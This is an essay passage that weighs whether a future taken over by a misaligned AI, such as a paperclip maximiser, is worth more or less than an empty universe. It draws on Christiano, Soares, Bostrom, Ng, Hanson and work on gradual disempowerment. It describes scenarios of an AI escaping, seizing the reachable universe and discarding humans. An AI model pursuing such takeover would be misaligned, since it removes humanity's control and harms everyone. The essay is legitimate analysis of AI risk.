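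In this model, the tests come first and the repetition afterwards, so a paperclip maximiser might do a thousand years of fascinating science and then run the same factory for a trillion years. Something similar happens in games. Strong chess players use many strategies, but the databases of perfect endgame play consist of moves that win without illustrating any idea a person could explain. People racing to finish a video game sometimes find a bug that skips nearly all of it, and from then on the best strategy is to use the bug every time.

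Another critic pointed out that mathematics will never run out of unsolved problems, and some might be relevant to filling the universe with paperclips. But an unsolved problem isn't necessarily useful to a paperclip maker. Intelligent rivals in other galaxies would give it a better reason to keep thinking, because a rival can always come up with something new.

Gathering information is also different from finding it interesting. A pocket calculator could work out the best number of tests in the table without being curious about the designs. Yudkowsky wasn't sure anybody would be there to see a paperclip maximiser's discoveries, and he was certain that nobody would be happy about them. His critics answered that an AI would have signals that track its progress towards its goal, and that happiness in humans may be much the same thing. Yudkowsky called this a factual mistake about how minds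 work, but at the time he hadn't published his own account of consciousness, so readers couldn't check it.

### AIs that aren't much like paperclip maximisers

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, thinks people's low opinion of futures run by unaligned AIs depends too much on the paperclip example. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he traces this opinion to a stereotype that AIs will have alien or "random" preferences unless people make extraordinary efforts to align them. His Twitter poll suggested to him that this stereotype influences many effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible.

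Barnett also considers whether aligned AIs are more likely to be conscious than unaligned ones, and finds considerations on both sides but no clear answer. One possible objection is that a human future is worth more because humans are certainly conscious, whereas unaligned AIs might have only a 70% chance of being conscious. He replies that AIs might also be more conscious than humans. If a conscious AI got twice as much welfare from the same resources, for example, the expected value would be 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 times the human figure, though nobody knows whether the multiplier should be 2, 1 or 0.1.

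He compares unaligned AIs with humans, which is a much harder test than comparing them with an empty universe. To be better than an empty universe, AIs only need lives that contain more good than bad. Even that isn't certain, because workers could suffer. A reader replied to his post that economic production probably won't be the main source of future beings. If that is right, the value of the future depends more on the minds that powerful agents choose to create than on the minds that do the work.

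Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar point in a 2018 post. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* describes the post as a discussion of whether an unaligned AI might be valuable by its own standards and even by ours. Christiano distinguishes between an AI whose welfare matters and an AI whose preferences it would be good to satisfy, and he thinks the preferences matter far more in the long run. If an AI wants some object that happens to be conscious and have good experiences, he expects little value to result, because nobody is designing the object to have those experiences. This is a reason to doubt that a paperclip maximiser would create much value as a by-product of making paperclips.

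Many people feel they should be happy for their AI descendants, whatever those descendants choose. Christiano thinks this comes from comparing AIs to children, and that a corporation is an equally good comparison. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising profit, or something once related to profit. That might be valuable in itself, but it isn't obvious.

Still, he thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors to humanity. He imagines building an AI by simulating a planet like Earth until evolution produces a civilisation, then handing that civilisation control of the real world, though he admits this is an implausible method. The simulated people wouldn't share all our values, but they would have come from roughly the same process as we did. If every civilisation did this, each would in effect give up its own planet and get a new one from another civilisation.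 To avoid handing the universe to a cruel civilisation, the simulators would first test whether the simulated people would be willing to make the same offer to others.

Christiano would count an AI as a good successor only if he preferred giving it control to accepting a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and the best future is worth 1,000,000, the gamble is worth 900,000, so an AI whose future was worth 800,000 would fail. His rough guess was that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms could recover 25% of the expected value that people lose by failing at alignment, or about 250,000 on this scale. He said that more thought could move his estimate down to 0% or above 90%.

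Someone who accepts Christiano's figure should reject the claim that a misaligned future is worth nothing on average. But the minds in his example evolved in a society and care about one another, so it isn't a defence of paperclip maximisers. One reader of the post argued that people would trust such a civilisation only because they expected its values to resemble theirs, and that this makes it aligned in the sense that matters.

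### Would a clever enough AI find out what is good?

If there are moral facts, a superintelligence might discover them and give up making paperclips. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that a machine better than humans in virtually every intellectual field would also be better at ethics, so it would see that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong and change its goal.

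Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that an AI could understand ethics perfectly and not care. An AI that only wants to win at the board game Go could work out that killing all humans would reduce the world's pleasure, and kill them anyway because it cares only about Go. For the discovery to change its goal, there would have to be objective moral facts, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn them, and learning them would have to compel the agent to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but notes that philosophers dispute all three claims and that nobody should give the combination a probability of zero.

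He adds that it might not save us even if it were true. Bostrom considered the possibility that the objectively correct morality is to maximise pleasure. The AI would then turn all the matter it could reach into hedonium, including our atoms, since human brains are a very inefficient way to produce pleasure. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which hedonium fills everything except the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years. With a hundred billion other galaxies available, sparing one would barely reduce the total pleasure.

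Häggström raises the hedonium case as a warning about human extinction, but by assumption the resulting universe would be as good as possible. Suppose someone gives the first of the three claims a 50% chance, and each later claim a 50% chance if the earlier ones are true. The chance that all three are true is then 12.5%. If the AI would reach the best attainable future in that case and make worthless paperclips in every other, the expected value of its universe is 125,000.

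The number would be lower if objective morality required something else. For instance, if only preventing suffering mattered, an empty universe would already be perfect. But this possibility can't bring the expected value below zero, because an AI that did the objectively best thing could always leave the universe empty. So even a small credence in the Moral Realism Tall Order is a reason to value a misaligned future slightly above zero on average. This reason doesn't apply to an AI that stays a paperclip maximiser.

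One intermediate possibility, which Häggström credits to the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, is that an AI's goal might change as it reflects and settle on one of a limited number of stable goals, some better than others. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) uses the term "natural alignment" for an AI finding the same moral values as humans. She considers two ways this might happen, through objective moral truths or through the convergence of moralities that evolve separately, and says that we can't simply rely on either. Such convergence also seems to need agents who gain by cooperating, and the paperclip maximiser in Bostrom's story has no equals to cooperate with.

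### An empty gallery

In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares (2023) agrees that a future full of strange minds having their own kind of fun would be a success, but he doesn't expect one. In one of his parables, an AI escapes, burns all life for fuel and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows. Vaguely human-shaped figures perform dances that satisfy drives the AI picked up in training. No two things the puppets say are alike, so the shows are complex in a technical sense. But the shows have no audience, and the AI itself never had feelings. It had itself taken apart long ago because a spectator doesn't help produce more shows.

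The parable is a good reply to anyone who infers value from complexity. It also suggests a problem for the society that Arun describes. A tool is kept only as long as it is useful. Farmers kept horses for ploughing until they had tractors, and an AI that needed scientists would have no reason to keep them once it had all the science it could use. If the scientists existed for the first million years of a trillion-year future, the universe would have minds for a millionth of that time.

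A paperclip maximiser's universe would be better than an empty one if the minds doing the AI's science had good lives. For that universe to be worth nothing, the AI would have to do its science without consciousness. It is hard to be very confident that a superintelligence wouldn't be conscious, because nobody knows why humans are. Humans may be conscious because of some peculiarity in how our ancestors came to understand one another, in which case a machine that developed differently could have the same abilities and feel nothing. Or any sufficiently capable mind may be conscious.

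Soares also doesn't expect an AI to create an audience on purpose. People have selfish desires, such as a liking for vanilla ice cream, and broad ones, such as wanting aliens to be satisfied in their own alien way. He thinks both kinds are human desires, and that his opponents wrongly assume any intelligent being will automatically have the broad ones. If we wished an alien ant queen well, for example, that wouldn't make her wish us well. He says he is stating his position here and not spending much time arguing for it.

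In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano objected that humans care a little about what even powerless creatures want, and that an AI might do the same. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, much lower than he thought Soares and Yudkowsky would put it. An AI's kindness could be very weak and still matter. If an AI had enough resources to support 10³⁸ simulated lives and gave people a trillionth of those resources, their share could still support 10²⁶ lives.

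Soares doubted that humans have quite this kind of kindness. He might pay five dollars to give all fish what they want, but he would rather spend the money helping them grow into beings who understand friendship. Another commenter thought an AI that cared about something humanlike would probably prefer an idealised version to the people who already exist. That would be a disaster for existing people, but it would matter less when comparing the outcome with an empty universe, because the idealised people would still count if they lived well.

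Another commenter asked why an AI with a trace of kindness shouldn't also have a trace of some other human preference, such as enjoying an enemy's suffering or exercising arbitrary power. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about people in ways that conflict with what they want, but said he was arguing only against the idea that it would not care about them at all. If the rest of the universe is worth nothing, what the AI does with that last trillionth could decide whether the total value is positive or negative.

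## Would a future that nobody steers also come out neutral?

In a future that nobody steers, no AI ever takes over, and competition for resources among people, companies, governments and many AIs determines what happens. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom asked whether such a world could become richer and more intelligent while losing everyone whose life was worth living. He was arguing against the comforting idea that evolution tends to produce more and more worthwhile forms of life.

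### What competition might remove

Bostrom imagined a society of uploads, which are computer programs that copy a person's brain in detail. An upload can buy skills instead of having them. It might start by paying a specialist firm to do its arithmetic, and go on to pay for its planning and conversation, until all that remains is a collection of modules trading with one another. The reasoning is roughly this:

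1. Consciousness, play and leisure use time, energy and computing power.
2. Under the new conditions, they earn less than they cost.
3. Some agents can do without them and still work just as well.
4. Those agents make more copies of themselves, or win more of the available resources.
5. Eventually nearly all resources belong to agents that do a great deal of productive work and experience nothing.

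Even a small disadvantage can have this effect. Suppose two lineages start at the same size and compete for a fixed stock of resources, and one leaves 1% fewer copies in each generation because it spends time on play. After 1,000 generations, the other lineage outnumbers it by about 23,000 to one.

By Sidgwick's standard, the result would be worth zero, like a universe of paperclips, even though no agent had a foolish goal. But Bostrom also described a milder outcome, in which the workers are still conscious and spend their whole lives on dull, repetitive labour. That world would be neutral only if the good and bad in it happened to cancel out.

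The argument for a neutral outcome therefore depends mainly on step 3, which assumes that an efficient mind need not be conscious. Bostrom accepted that the most efficient minds might be organised much like ours, but he saw no compelling reason to count on it. Step 1 could also fail. If certain kinds of thinking produce consciousness without using extra resources, an agent saves no resources by trying to get rid of it.

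Step 2 is less certain for play and art than it looks, because waste can be useful. A peacock's tail impresses peahens because it is wasteful. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller suggested in *Waste is good* (1999) that consciousness itself may be one of our wasteful sexual displays. If so, it would last only as long as such displays remained useful, and agents that could inspect one another's code might not need to show off at all.

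Step 4 holds only if the slower lineage loses something. If property rights were secure, it could keep its own galaxy for ever, however many hard-working neighbours it had. Bostrom proposed global coordination to change which traits succeed, and he thought that under some conditions nothing else would work. This might require a great deal of central power, and Carlsmith worries about such power in any agent that gains control of everything.

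### Losing influence without a takeover

Nobody can make uploads yet, but a similar process could start from ordinary business decisions. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control of the future without any AI seizing power. Economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and create things. As AIs take over these roles, people lose that leverage, and voting and consumer choice may become too weak to make up for it.

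Each change could make the next one easier. A company replaces its staff, and then its managers, because its competitors have done so. A government that gets its revenue from automated firms has less reason to listen to voters. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the argument, singles out changes in culture. In the past, cultures had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. Once AIs do the work, a culture can spread even if it is very bad for people.

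*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could start drifting away from those values before any AI competes on its own.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this leave out resistance. The feedback in them always makes the danger worse, as if people would watch their society fail without organising, striking or changing the law. He compares beliefs about AI to a bank run, in which customers who expect a sound bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. The expectation of powerful AI could likewise cause social upheaval before the AI arrives. His objection is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but resistance can also fail or leave something worse in place.

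People also have to notice a loss before they can resist it. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that they may not notice a cultural loss, because culture shapes the preferences they use to judge it. Someone who has gradually come to want what an AI-made culture offers may feel that nothing has gone wrong. The argument is hard to test, though, since contentment would count as evidence of the problem. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether today's institutions serve people as well as Kulveit and colleagues assume.

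Kulveit and colleagues consider permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe because humanity would lose its potential. They compare the outcome with what people could have had, not with an empty universe. The European aristocracy lost most of its power after the Industrial Revolution, and the world didn't become worthless. The future could be well above zero if the AIs that displace people have good lives, or far below zero if their lives are miserable. Disempowerment would lead to a neutral future only if something like Bostrom's step 3 is also true.

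### Evolution has already produced minds

Life on Earth is evidence that unguided competition can lead to good and bad things. Nobody guided natural selection, yet some descendants of the first simple organisms feel pain and pleasure.

In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng started from the same premise as Bostrom, that a feature which uses resources will disappear unless its benefits outweigh that use. The human brain makes up about 2–3% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy, and Ng had little doubt that consciousness accounts for some of that energy. Consciousness can be worth the energy it uses only if it changes what an animal does, because awareness of a predator doesn't help an animal that stays where it is.

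A fixed reflex would take fewer resources, and Ng noted that we pull a hand away from a flame before we feel the pain. But there are too many situations for genes to specify the best response to each. European oystercatchers, for example, have to learn how to open mussels. Slow learners often die, but those that succeed can use the same skill on other shellfish. Ng thought that pleasure and pain guide such flexible animals by rewarding them for eating and punishing them for getting hurt.

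Bostrom and Ng therefore disagree about whether a flexible mind must be conscious. Ng assumed that every animal capable of flexible choice is conscious, because he found it hard to imagine one that wasn't. He admitted that some of his assumptions needed more study, and pointed out that a computer can learn from experience at chess, so learning alone doesn't prove consciousness. Language models now handle many situations their makers never listed, and nobody knows whether they feel anything. Even if feelings were the best solution evolution could reach, engineers may find a more efficient one that doesn't involve them.

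Earth is also a biased sample, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where evolution had produced minds. Our existence shows that unguided competition can produce sentience, but not how often it does. Evolution on Earth also produced minds where there were none before, whereas Bostrom's concern is whether competition would keep existing minds once something more efficient was available.

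### Does nature contain more suffering than joy?

Ng thought evolution's result was probably bad overall, not neutral. A bullfrog lays between 6,000 and 20,000 eggs in a brood. In a stable population, a pair of frogs will on average leave only two offspring that go on to breed. Most of the rest starve, get eaten or die in some other way long before they are old enough to mate. Ng argued that animals like these probably experience more suffering than enjoyment in their short lives.

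He also had a mathematical argument. Suppose that for every animal that succeeds in reproducing, n animals fail. The successful animal feels an amount of enjoyment E, which costs its body C_E in energy or other resources, and each failure feels an amount of suffering S at a cost of C_S. The gap between the reward and the punishment, E + S, is what motivates the animals. Natural selection favours the largest gap for a given total cost, C_E + nC_S. If S′ and E′ are the extra feeling from one more unit of cost, the best balance is where

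S′(C_S) = n × E′(C_E)

An extra unit of suffering has to do n times as much good as an extra unit of enjoyment, because it has to be produced in all n failures. Ng assumed that suffering and enjoyment take the same resources to produce and that both have diminishing returns. Each failure then suffers less than each success enjoys, which he called a kind of "God-made" fairness. But he concluded from a diagram that the failures' greater numbers would outweigh this, making total suffering, nS, greater than enjoyment, E.

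The diagram misled him. Together with the economist Zach Groff, Ng corrected the argument in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (2019). Their counterexample makes the amount of feeling equal to the cost raised to the power ¾. The formula then gives E = n³S. With ten failures for each success, the successful animal's enjoyment is 1,000 times the suffering of one failure, and 100 times the suffering of all ten. Other powers give very different results:

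| Amount of feeling | Enjoyment of one success | Suffering of each failure | Total suffering of ten failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the power ¼ | 1 | 0.46 | 4.6 |
| Cost to the power ½ | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Cost to the power ¾ | 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

All three curves have diminishing returns, as Ng's original argument required. But suffering is certain to exceed enjoyment only under a stronger condition, that the square of the curve also has diminishing returns. Groff and Ng found no obvious biological evidence on whether this condition holds, and concluded that evolutionary theory alone gives no reason to expect more suffering than enjoyment, or the reverse.

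Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic curve, because people's senses often work like that. Most people can see that an 11-centimetre line is longer than a 10-centimetre one, but not that a 101-centimetre line is longer than a 100-centimetre one. With this curve, enjoyment exceeds suffering when animals have few resources for producing feelings, and the reverse is true when they have many. If more resources mean more intense experience, creatures with stronger feelings would tend to be worse off. But Groff and Ng offer the curve as an illustration, and they warn that more resources may not mean more intense experience.

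The model may not describe animals well in any case. A tadpole that dies on its first day has much the same pain system as one that survives to breed, so natural selection may be unable to make the first suffer less without dulling the second's sense of danger. Groff and Ng add that the ratio of failures to successes would matter less if feelings evolved mainly to help animals concentrate on threats and opportunities. And if most newly hatched animals don't yet feel anything, their large numbers don't add to the total suffering. Groff similarly cautions in *How much do wild animals suffer?* that the correction doesn't show that enjoyment predominates.

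Ng's original conclusion suggested that selection tends to produce more suffering than joy whenever it works through feelings, so an unsteered future full of competing minds might be worse than an empty one. The correction leaves it unknown whether there would be more suffering or more joy, but that doesn't make the outcome neutral. If a competitive future has an even chance of scoring 1,000,000 or −1,000,000, its expected value is zero, but the actual future will be either wonderful or terrible.

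The evidence from animals may also be a poor guide to a society of machines. A firm that designs artificial workers can test a thousand designs without letting any of them starve, and can delete the failures before they feel anything. But it could also make far more minds than have ever existed in nature, and give them whatever feelings make them work hardest.

### Should we welcome strange descendants?

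The economist Robin Hanson has long expected competition to shape the future, and on The Not Unreasonable Podcast he called it one of the most robust guides to what strange worlds will be like. But he is much less worried than Bostrom about where it leads. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that people fear AIs because they evolved to fear strange and powerful rivals. He thinks this instinct is mistaken about AIs, because they will be "literally our descendants", and natural selection favours helping one's descendants even when they are very different.

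*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about cultural evolution, disputes that AIs would "literally" be our descendants and argues that Hanson fails to distinguish memes from genes. An AI could inherit people's ideas but not their DNA. In any case, descent doesn't settle what a future is worth. Natural selection favours tapeworms that leave many descendants, but people don't take that as a reason to want more tapeworms.

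Hanson's view depends on more than ancestry. As Carlsmith reconstructs it in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Hanson denies two claims made by people who worry about AI: that AIs are more likely than future humans to kill everyone and seize power, and that they are more likely to have values that lead to a future worth about zero. He therefore regards the extra fear of AIs as partiality towards our own kind. Carlsmith says the argument depends on whether Hanson is right to deny these claims. If AI values are more likely to produce a worthless future, preferring human descendants isn't mere prejudice.

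Caplan asked Hanson to score several futures from 0 (the worst) to 10 (the best). Hanson gave a 2 to humans carrying on without AI until they died out naturally. He gave a 5 to reaching the age of "ems", his word for uploads, because civilisation would then have a decent chance of lasting longer. If biological humans went extinct a year later, he lowered the score only to 4.9. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2016) that this was what he had expected and feared. Hanson had stressed that his values had no bearing on the quality of his book about ems. The scores don't show whether he thinks a future without humans is better than an empty universe, because 0 meant the worst future, which need not be an empty one.

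Ems are an easier case than other AIs, because they copy human brains. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz presents a dialogue between "Robin" and "Katja" about the harder case. Katja imagines a world where nothing happens except that a number in a ledger gets bigger. She is fairly sure it would lack what she cares about, even though she can't say exactly what that is. Robin asks whether she would be horrified to find that her own behaviour came down to wanting respect and high status. He has a point, since people's motives are often less noble than they think. But someone who chases status also enjoys winning it, has friends and falls in love, and none of that happens in the ledger world.

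Hanson's critics also reply that we haven't yet seen how far values can drift, because human biology has limited the drift so far. A hunter-gatherer from 10,000 years ago would find a modern city bewildering, but would recognise parents playing with their children, people grieving, and friends laughing over a meal. Religions, laws and technologies have changed enormously since then, but human brains and bodies have changed very little. If AIs replaced people, that limit would no longer apply.

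This reply is weaker than it seems if the standard is cosmopolitan. A civilisation without parenthood, grief or laughter might still be full of other kinds of good lives, and Hanson would be right to call us partial if we dismissed it. But shared biology also passed on the ability to feel. However strange each human generation seemed to the last, its members inherited nervous systems that let them enjoy things and suffer. AIs trained on human writing inherit much of human culture but no nervous system, so we can't tell from the worthwhile lives of past generations whether AIs would feel anything at all.

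## What does the choice of baseline change in practice?

Nobody knows whether future AIs will feel anything, but governments, companies and donors have to decide now how hard to work at preventing an AI takeover. The word "paperclips" describes one possible result of a takeover, but they need odds for many outcomes, including some that look nothing like it. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* (Soares and Bensinger, 2022) offers a scale of outcomes and some odds for them. Rob Bensinger, who worked with Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, devised many of the classes of outcome, and Soares supplied the numbers.

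### From Strong Utopia to Strong Dystopia

The scale sorts futures by what happens to the part of the universe that our descendants could in principle reach. The two dystopias are worse than an empty universe, and every other category is at least as good as one.

| Class | What it covers | Misaligned AI | Humans alone, without superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the possible value | under 0.5% | 14% |
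| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as glorious, merely human civilisations everywhere | under 0.5% | 68% |
| Pretty Good | At least as good as filling space with lives like a fairly happy person's in 2022 | under 0.5% | 3% |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than that, no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of consciousness | 10% | 7% |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no consciousness | 90% | 7% |
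| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | under 0.5% | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |

Soares called his numbers off-the-cuff and unstable, and expected to find some of them inconsistent if he thought about them longer. He published them because words like "unlikely" would have been even less informative.

Molecular squiggles are the essay's example of Unconscious Meh, but the two Meh classes cover everything from zero up to just short of a universe packed with fairly happy people. If happy people lived in a tenth of the galaxies and squiggles filled the rest, that would be Conscious Meh, even though it would be enormously better than the present world. Soares gives misaligned AI very low odds of producing something worse than an empty universe, and very low odds of reaching Pretty Good. Someone could accept both without thinking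 that the result is neutral on average.

The nine-to-one split reflects Soares's view that human consciousness was a fairly contingent accident of evolution. He was about 90% sure that fewer than one in a hundred randomly produced superintelligences would be conscious. To show that something can steer the world without feeling anything, he imagined a time machine that takes random actions and resets time whenever the universe fails to fill up with paperclips. It never plans or learns, yet obstacles to paperclips would seem to disappear. A reader objected that a falling anvil would probably break the machine first, and a broken machine can't reset time. Even if the machine worked, it would show only that steering the world doesn't, in principle, require consciousness. An AI that makes paperclips by reasoning works differently, and might feel something while it reasons.

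Another reader asked whether "misaligned AI" was bad by definition. Bensinger replied that he took it to mean an AI that permanently takes control and does something other than exactly what people wanted, whether the difference is small or large. If an AI did what people wanted without anyone having tried to make it do so, he would call it "aligned by default" and leave it out of this column. This definition matters when comparing forecasts, because an optimist who expects training on human writing to produce decent values may agree with Soares about the misaligned cases but think there will be fewer of them.

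### What if aliens take over instead?

The last column of the table assumes that nothing from outside ever interferes. Soares thought this unrealistic. He gave an 80% chance that humans who never built superintelligence would eventually lose their part of the universe, 50% to evolved aliens and 30% to an AI built by aliens. Once he allowed for this, the chance of either utopia fell from 82% to about 18%, and the combined chance of the two Meh classes rose to nearly 60%.

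If alien-built AIs behave like ours would, these combined odds, which are rounded, imply that an alien takeover has about a 40% chance of being Pretty Good, a 50% chance of being either kind of Meh, and a 5% chance of being a Weak Dystopia. That is much better than his forecast for misaligned AI. His reason is that aliens would have come from a process like the one that produced us. Creatures that had to raise young and live in groups are more likely to care about something we recognise than a system would be if its developers trained it to be as capable as possible, as soon as possible.

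He was far from sure of this. He put only one-to-two or one-to-three odds on many advanced alien species being sentient, and warned that he was generalising from a single example. He also thought it plausible that, on reflection, people would prefer a universe of non-conscious aliens with a rich history and a weird culture to an empty one. Anyone who agrees with Sidgwick that value needs consciousness would have to assign those aliens no value.

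### A one per cent chance of the worst

Even very small probabilities can decide whether the average is above or below zero. Put an empty universe at 0, the best future at +100 and the worst at −100. Suppose a misaligned AI has a 99% chance of producing a future worth exactly 0 and a 1% chance of producing the worst. The expected value is

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (−100) = −1

If the best future replaces the worst, the average becomes +1. In both cases, someone who predicts paperclips will almost certainly be right, but will have left out the unlikely outcome, which is the only one that affects the average.

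Soares's odds also leave the sign unknown. They put Strong Dystopia at 0.4% and Strong Utopia at 0.1%, which would give about −0.3 if everything else were worth 0. But if the 10% of futures that are Conscious Meh were worth 5 on average, they would add 0.5 and bring the total to +0.2. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within a fraction of a percentage point.

Whether −1 is large depends on the baseline. It is tiny compared with +100, the value of the best future. But if the best future is a million times as good as the present world, as the earlier examples assumed, then a future worth −1 is as far below an empty universe in value as ten thousand present worlds would be above it.

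### Is a takeover worse than a pandemic that kills everyone?

A donor might have to choose between preventing an AI takeover and preventing some other cause of extinction, such as an engineered pandemic. If the average value of the future is H when people stay in control, T after a takeover and E after the pandemic, then preventing the takeover is worth H − T and preventing the pandemic is worth H − E.

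| H | T | E | Preventing the takeover | Preventing the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | −1 | 0 | 101 | 100 |
| 100 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 100 |
| 5 | −1 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| −5 | −1 | 0 | −4 | −5 |

If people would make nearly the best of the universe, it hardly matters whether a takeover is worth 0 or −1. Christiano's guess that flourishing unaligned AIs might recover a quarter of the lost value matters more, because it would reduce the value of preventing the takeover by a quarter. If the human future would be mediocre, worth only 5 on the same scale, then valuing the takeover at −1 instead of 0 makes it 20% more important to prevent.

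The last row is for someone who expects so much suffering under human control that the future is worth less than nothing. On these numbers, preventing either disaster makes the distant future worse. But the sums leave out everyone now alive, how likely each disaster is, and how much a donation would reduce the risk. Those last two factors will often matter more than the difference between 100 and 101.

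So a good deal depends on whether H is positive. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argued that it is in a 2018 essay, *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They expected future people to care at least somewhat about others and to have much better tools for acting on that concern. They didn't extrapolate from the present, because it is unclear whether the lives of people, farmed animals and wild animals add up to more good than bad. They also pointed out that extinction is permanent, whereas our descendants could still decide not to colonise space if they concluded that it would do more harm than good.

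The option is worth least where people would need it most, because a cruel or careless civilisation wouldn't ask whether it should expand, and one locked in competition might not be able to stop. The same argument makes a takeover look worse than it does in the table, because a paperclip maximiser will use whatever it can reach, and people will have no later chance to reconsider.

### Most human futures may also miss

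H could be as low as 5 without wars or tyranny. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that people could survive this century, live well, and still lose most of what the future could have been worth. "Eutopia" is their word for a future close to the best. According to *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the argument, the target is so narrow that nobody is likely to hit it unless some future beings try hard to find out what is best and then try to bring it about.

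This sounds like Yudkowsky's claim about fragile values, except that a future that falls short of the best can still be worth something. The summary describes a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion people alive at any time. Almost everyone would be delighted to learn it was coming. Whether it is close to the best possible future depends on how we measure value. The summary uses gambles, so a future X is twice as good as Y if a coin toss between X and extinction within a few hundred years is exactly as good as getting Y for certain.

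Bostrom thought our supercluster could support 10²³ biological humans at once, a trillion times as many as live in the common-sense utopia. If value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, the common-sense utopia has a trillionth of the value of that future. By the gambling definition, someone who values futures this way should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for any gamble that offers a better than one-in-a-trillion chance of the larger future and extinction otherwise. Hardly anyone would take that gamble, so most people's values seem to level off well before they reach the limits of physics, at least when they think about gambles. Someone whose values level off early enough could put the common-sense utopia at 90 instead of nearly zero.

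Values that level off don't guarantee a high score, because a future can go wrong in other ways. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), the series that includes the essay, also considers value as a product of factors. If ten things have to go well, and each goes 80% as well as it could, the product is only about 11% of the maximum. A reader of Soares's essay wrote that even if people solve the alignment problem, they might use their obedient AIs unwisely, with each group following its short-term incentives "off a cliff". The reader thought this roughly halved the odds of a good outcome.

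Moorhouse and MacAskill separate Surviving, the probability of avoiding a future worth nearly nothing, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we avoid it. They think we are closer to the maximum on Surviving than on Flourishing. Suppose Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10 out of 100, so the expected value is 8. Raising Surviving to 90% adds 1, while raising Flourishing to 20 adds 8. If Flourishing were already at 90, there would be much less room to improve it, and the same gain in Surviving would add 9.

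The definition of Surviving treats extinction and a paperclip takeover alike, as futures worth about zero. This simplification is harmless if Flourishing is high. But if Flourishing is 1, an 80% chance of surviving contributes 0.8 to the total, and if the other 20% consisted of takeovers worth −1 each, they would subtract 0.2, a quarter of that. We therefore need to check more carefully whether a paperclip future is worth zero if we expect people to do badly with the future.

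### A goal that is nearly right

Developers who can't align an AI perfectly might still be able to give it some concern for minds. Whether they should depends partly on what they compare the result with. Suppose one AI ignores minds and its future is worth 0. A second AI, whose goal is nearly right, has a 60% chance of producing a future worth 20, a 10% chance of producing the worst future, worth −100, and a 30% chance of producing one worth 0. Its expected value is 12 − 10 = +2.

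The two AIs fall 100 and 98 short of the best future, so by that measure they look like almost the same failure. Compared with an empty universe, the first is neutral, while the second is worth +2 on average but carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome. If that chance rises to 15%, and the chance of a future worth nothing falls by the same amount, the average drops from +2 to −3. A developer who thinks only about the distance from the best future could easily overlook this increase in risk.

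Soares noticed the same trade-off with aliens. Those who share some of our concerns are more likely to make a universe much better than one full of squiggles, but also more likely to make one much worse. He guessed that the shared concerns were good on balance. Someone who agrees would prefer the nearly right AI, but should still work hard to rule out the worst near misses, such as a goal with its sign reversed.

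### Who else would have used the galaxies?

The scores for extinction so far assume that the universe stays empty once humans have gone. Other life on Earth might evolve intelligence, or aliens might arrive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz considered both possibilities, and preferred a future run by our descendants because it is more likely to match what we would value on reflection.

Soares argued that we should expect aliens, and said his argument owed a lot to Hanson. If intelligent life is common, expanding civilisations will eventually occupy most of the universe, leaving no room for species that evolve late. So a species that sees an empty sky should be early in cosmic history, as we seem to be. But aliens can't be very close, or they would have reached Earth before humans evolved. Intelligent life might have appeared here about 100 million years sooner, so he expected the nearest aliens to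 be more than 100 million light years away. He described the evidence as weak to moderate.

If he is right, extinction and a takeover have different consequences. A paperclip maximiser would expand until it met somebody strong enough to stop it, and would keep everything it had reached. A pandemic that killed everyone would leave the stars for whoever came next. Soares wrote that if the nearest aliens were 500 million years away, our extinction would waste the stellar fuel in a sphere of about that radius. This seems too strong, because a star like the Sun burns for about ten billion years, and visitors who set out soon at close to the speed of light would find most of its fuel left.

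Suppose there is a 60% chance that aliens would eventually settle our region, and that a third of advanced species lose control to an AI of their own, which was Soares's "wild" guess. If those AIs produce nothing of value and the remaining aliens produce futures worth 10 on average, extinction is worth

0.6 × 2/3 × 10 = 4

With H at 100, this changes little, because preventing the pandemic is worth 96 and preventing a takeover whose outcome is worth 0 is worth 100. With H at 5, preventing the pandemic is worth 1 and preventing the takeover is worth 5, so preventing the takeover is five times as important. If aliens are typically cruel, the argument reverses, because extinction would be worth less than nothing, while a paperclip maximiser would keep the aliens out.

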